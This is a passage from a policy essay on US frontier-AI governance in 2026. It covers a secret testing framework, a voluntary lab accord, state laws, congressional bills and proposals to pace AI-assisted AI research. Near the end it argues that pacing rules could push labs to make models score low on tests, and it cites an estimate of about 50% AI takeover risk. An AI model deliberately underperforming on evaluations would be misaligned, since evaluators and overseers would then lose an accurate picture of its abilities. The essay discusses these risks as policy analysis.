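The administration met its 1 August deadline and planned to discuss the framework with companies that week (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). But it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A secret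 standard may still improve testing, but outsiders can't tell whether a lab met it. If a lab cites the standard to explain a delay, its customers and investors can't check that explanation.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. It covers internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

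The accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each lab can therefore choose its own auditor, and two labs that pass may have taken very different tests.

State laws carry penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

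These laws mainly change who is told, and how soon. Faster reporting would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI admitted its role about two days after it discovered the break-in. The warnings that staff had missed in May and June contained more useful information. An audit might have found that nobody was monitoring those tests, if the auditor had looked at internal research as well as products.

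In early December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of them law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

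The SAFE AI Act fits the evidence best, because an evaluator inside OpenAI might have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, and a check at release would have missed them. But most of the draft act's measures would take 18 months to start. OpenAI would announce about 23 more models or model families in that time if it kept up its 2026 pace.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Amodei called for a slowdown in September and set out a plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using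 a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would delay a lab by less than its full length, because the lab could keep working with its older model. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, and the next model takes longer to build than the wait, then

delay = wait × (1 − 1/s)

A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the next model by only 20 to 30 days if s = 1.5, but by 40 to 60 days if s = 3. The rule therefore slows labs most when AI is speeding up research most, which is when testers need the time. METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report came out 97 days after the report's cut-off date, so a 90-day wait would have been slightly too short for a review like that.

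Pacing would require someone to decide when a model counts as "much stronger". In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Labs now benefit from high scores, but a rule that made them wait after a big jump would give them a reason to score low. A lab could test its model with a poor harness or a small budget, or split one large improvement into several small ones. Pacing would therefore depend on independent tests even more than honest marketing does.

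Labs can pause on their own, at least briefly. OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face attack, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskiest reinforcement learning. Christiano argues for slowing down now, until companies and governments are able to stop safely. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build as fast as they can (Christiano and Wiblin). If he is even roughly right, a delay of 20 to 30 days per model is very small compared with that risk.

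David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios' *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The charge has some force against the compulsory assessments and testing, since a company as large as Anthropic can afford them more easily than a new rival can. It is less convincing against the wait, which would apply first to the lab with the strongest model, arguably Anthropic in early December.

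Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, offer a version of pacing that tries to avoid this problem. They would first define when automated AI research becomes dangerous. The government would wait until a lab crossed that threshold before encouraging it to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading existing AI. They also want any policy to avoid putting cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage or concentrating power in a few companies. They are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

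An American rule would not bind Chinese developers, who could use the wait to catch up. That supports the employees' request for an international effort, and Fist and colleagues' proposal to develop ways for countries that distrust each other to verify an agreement. Until such methods exist, a short wait is easier to defend than a long one, because it gives testers some time without giving up much of the American lead.
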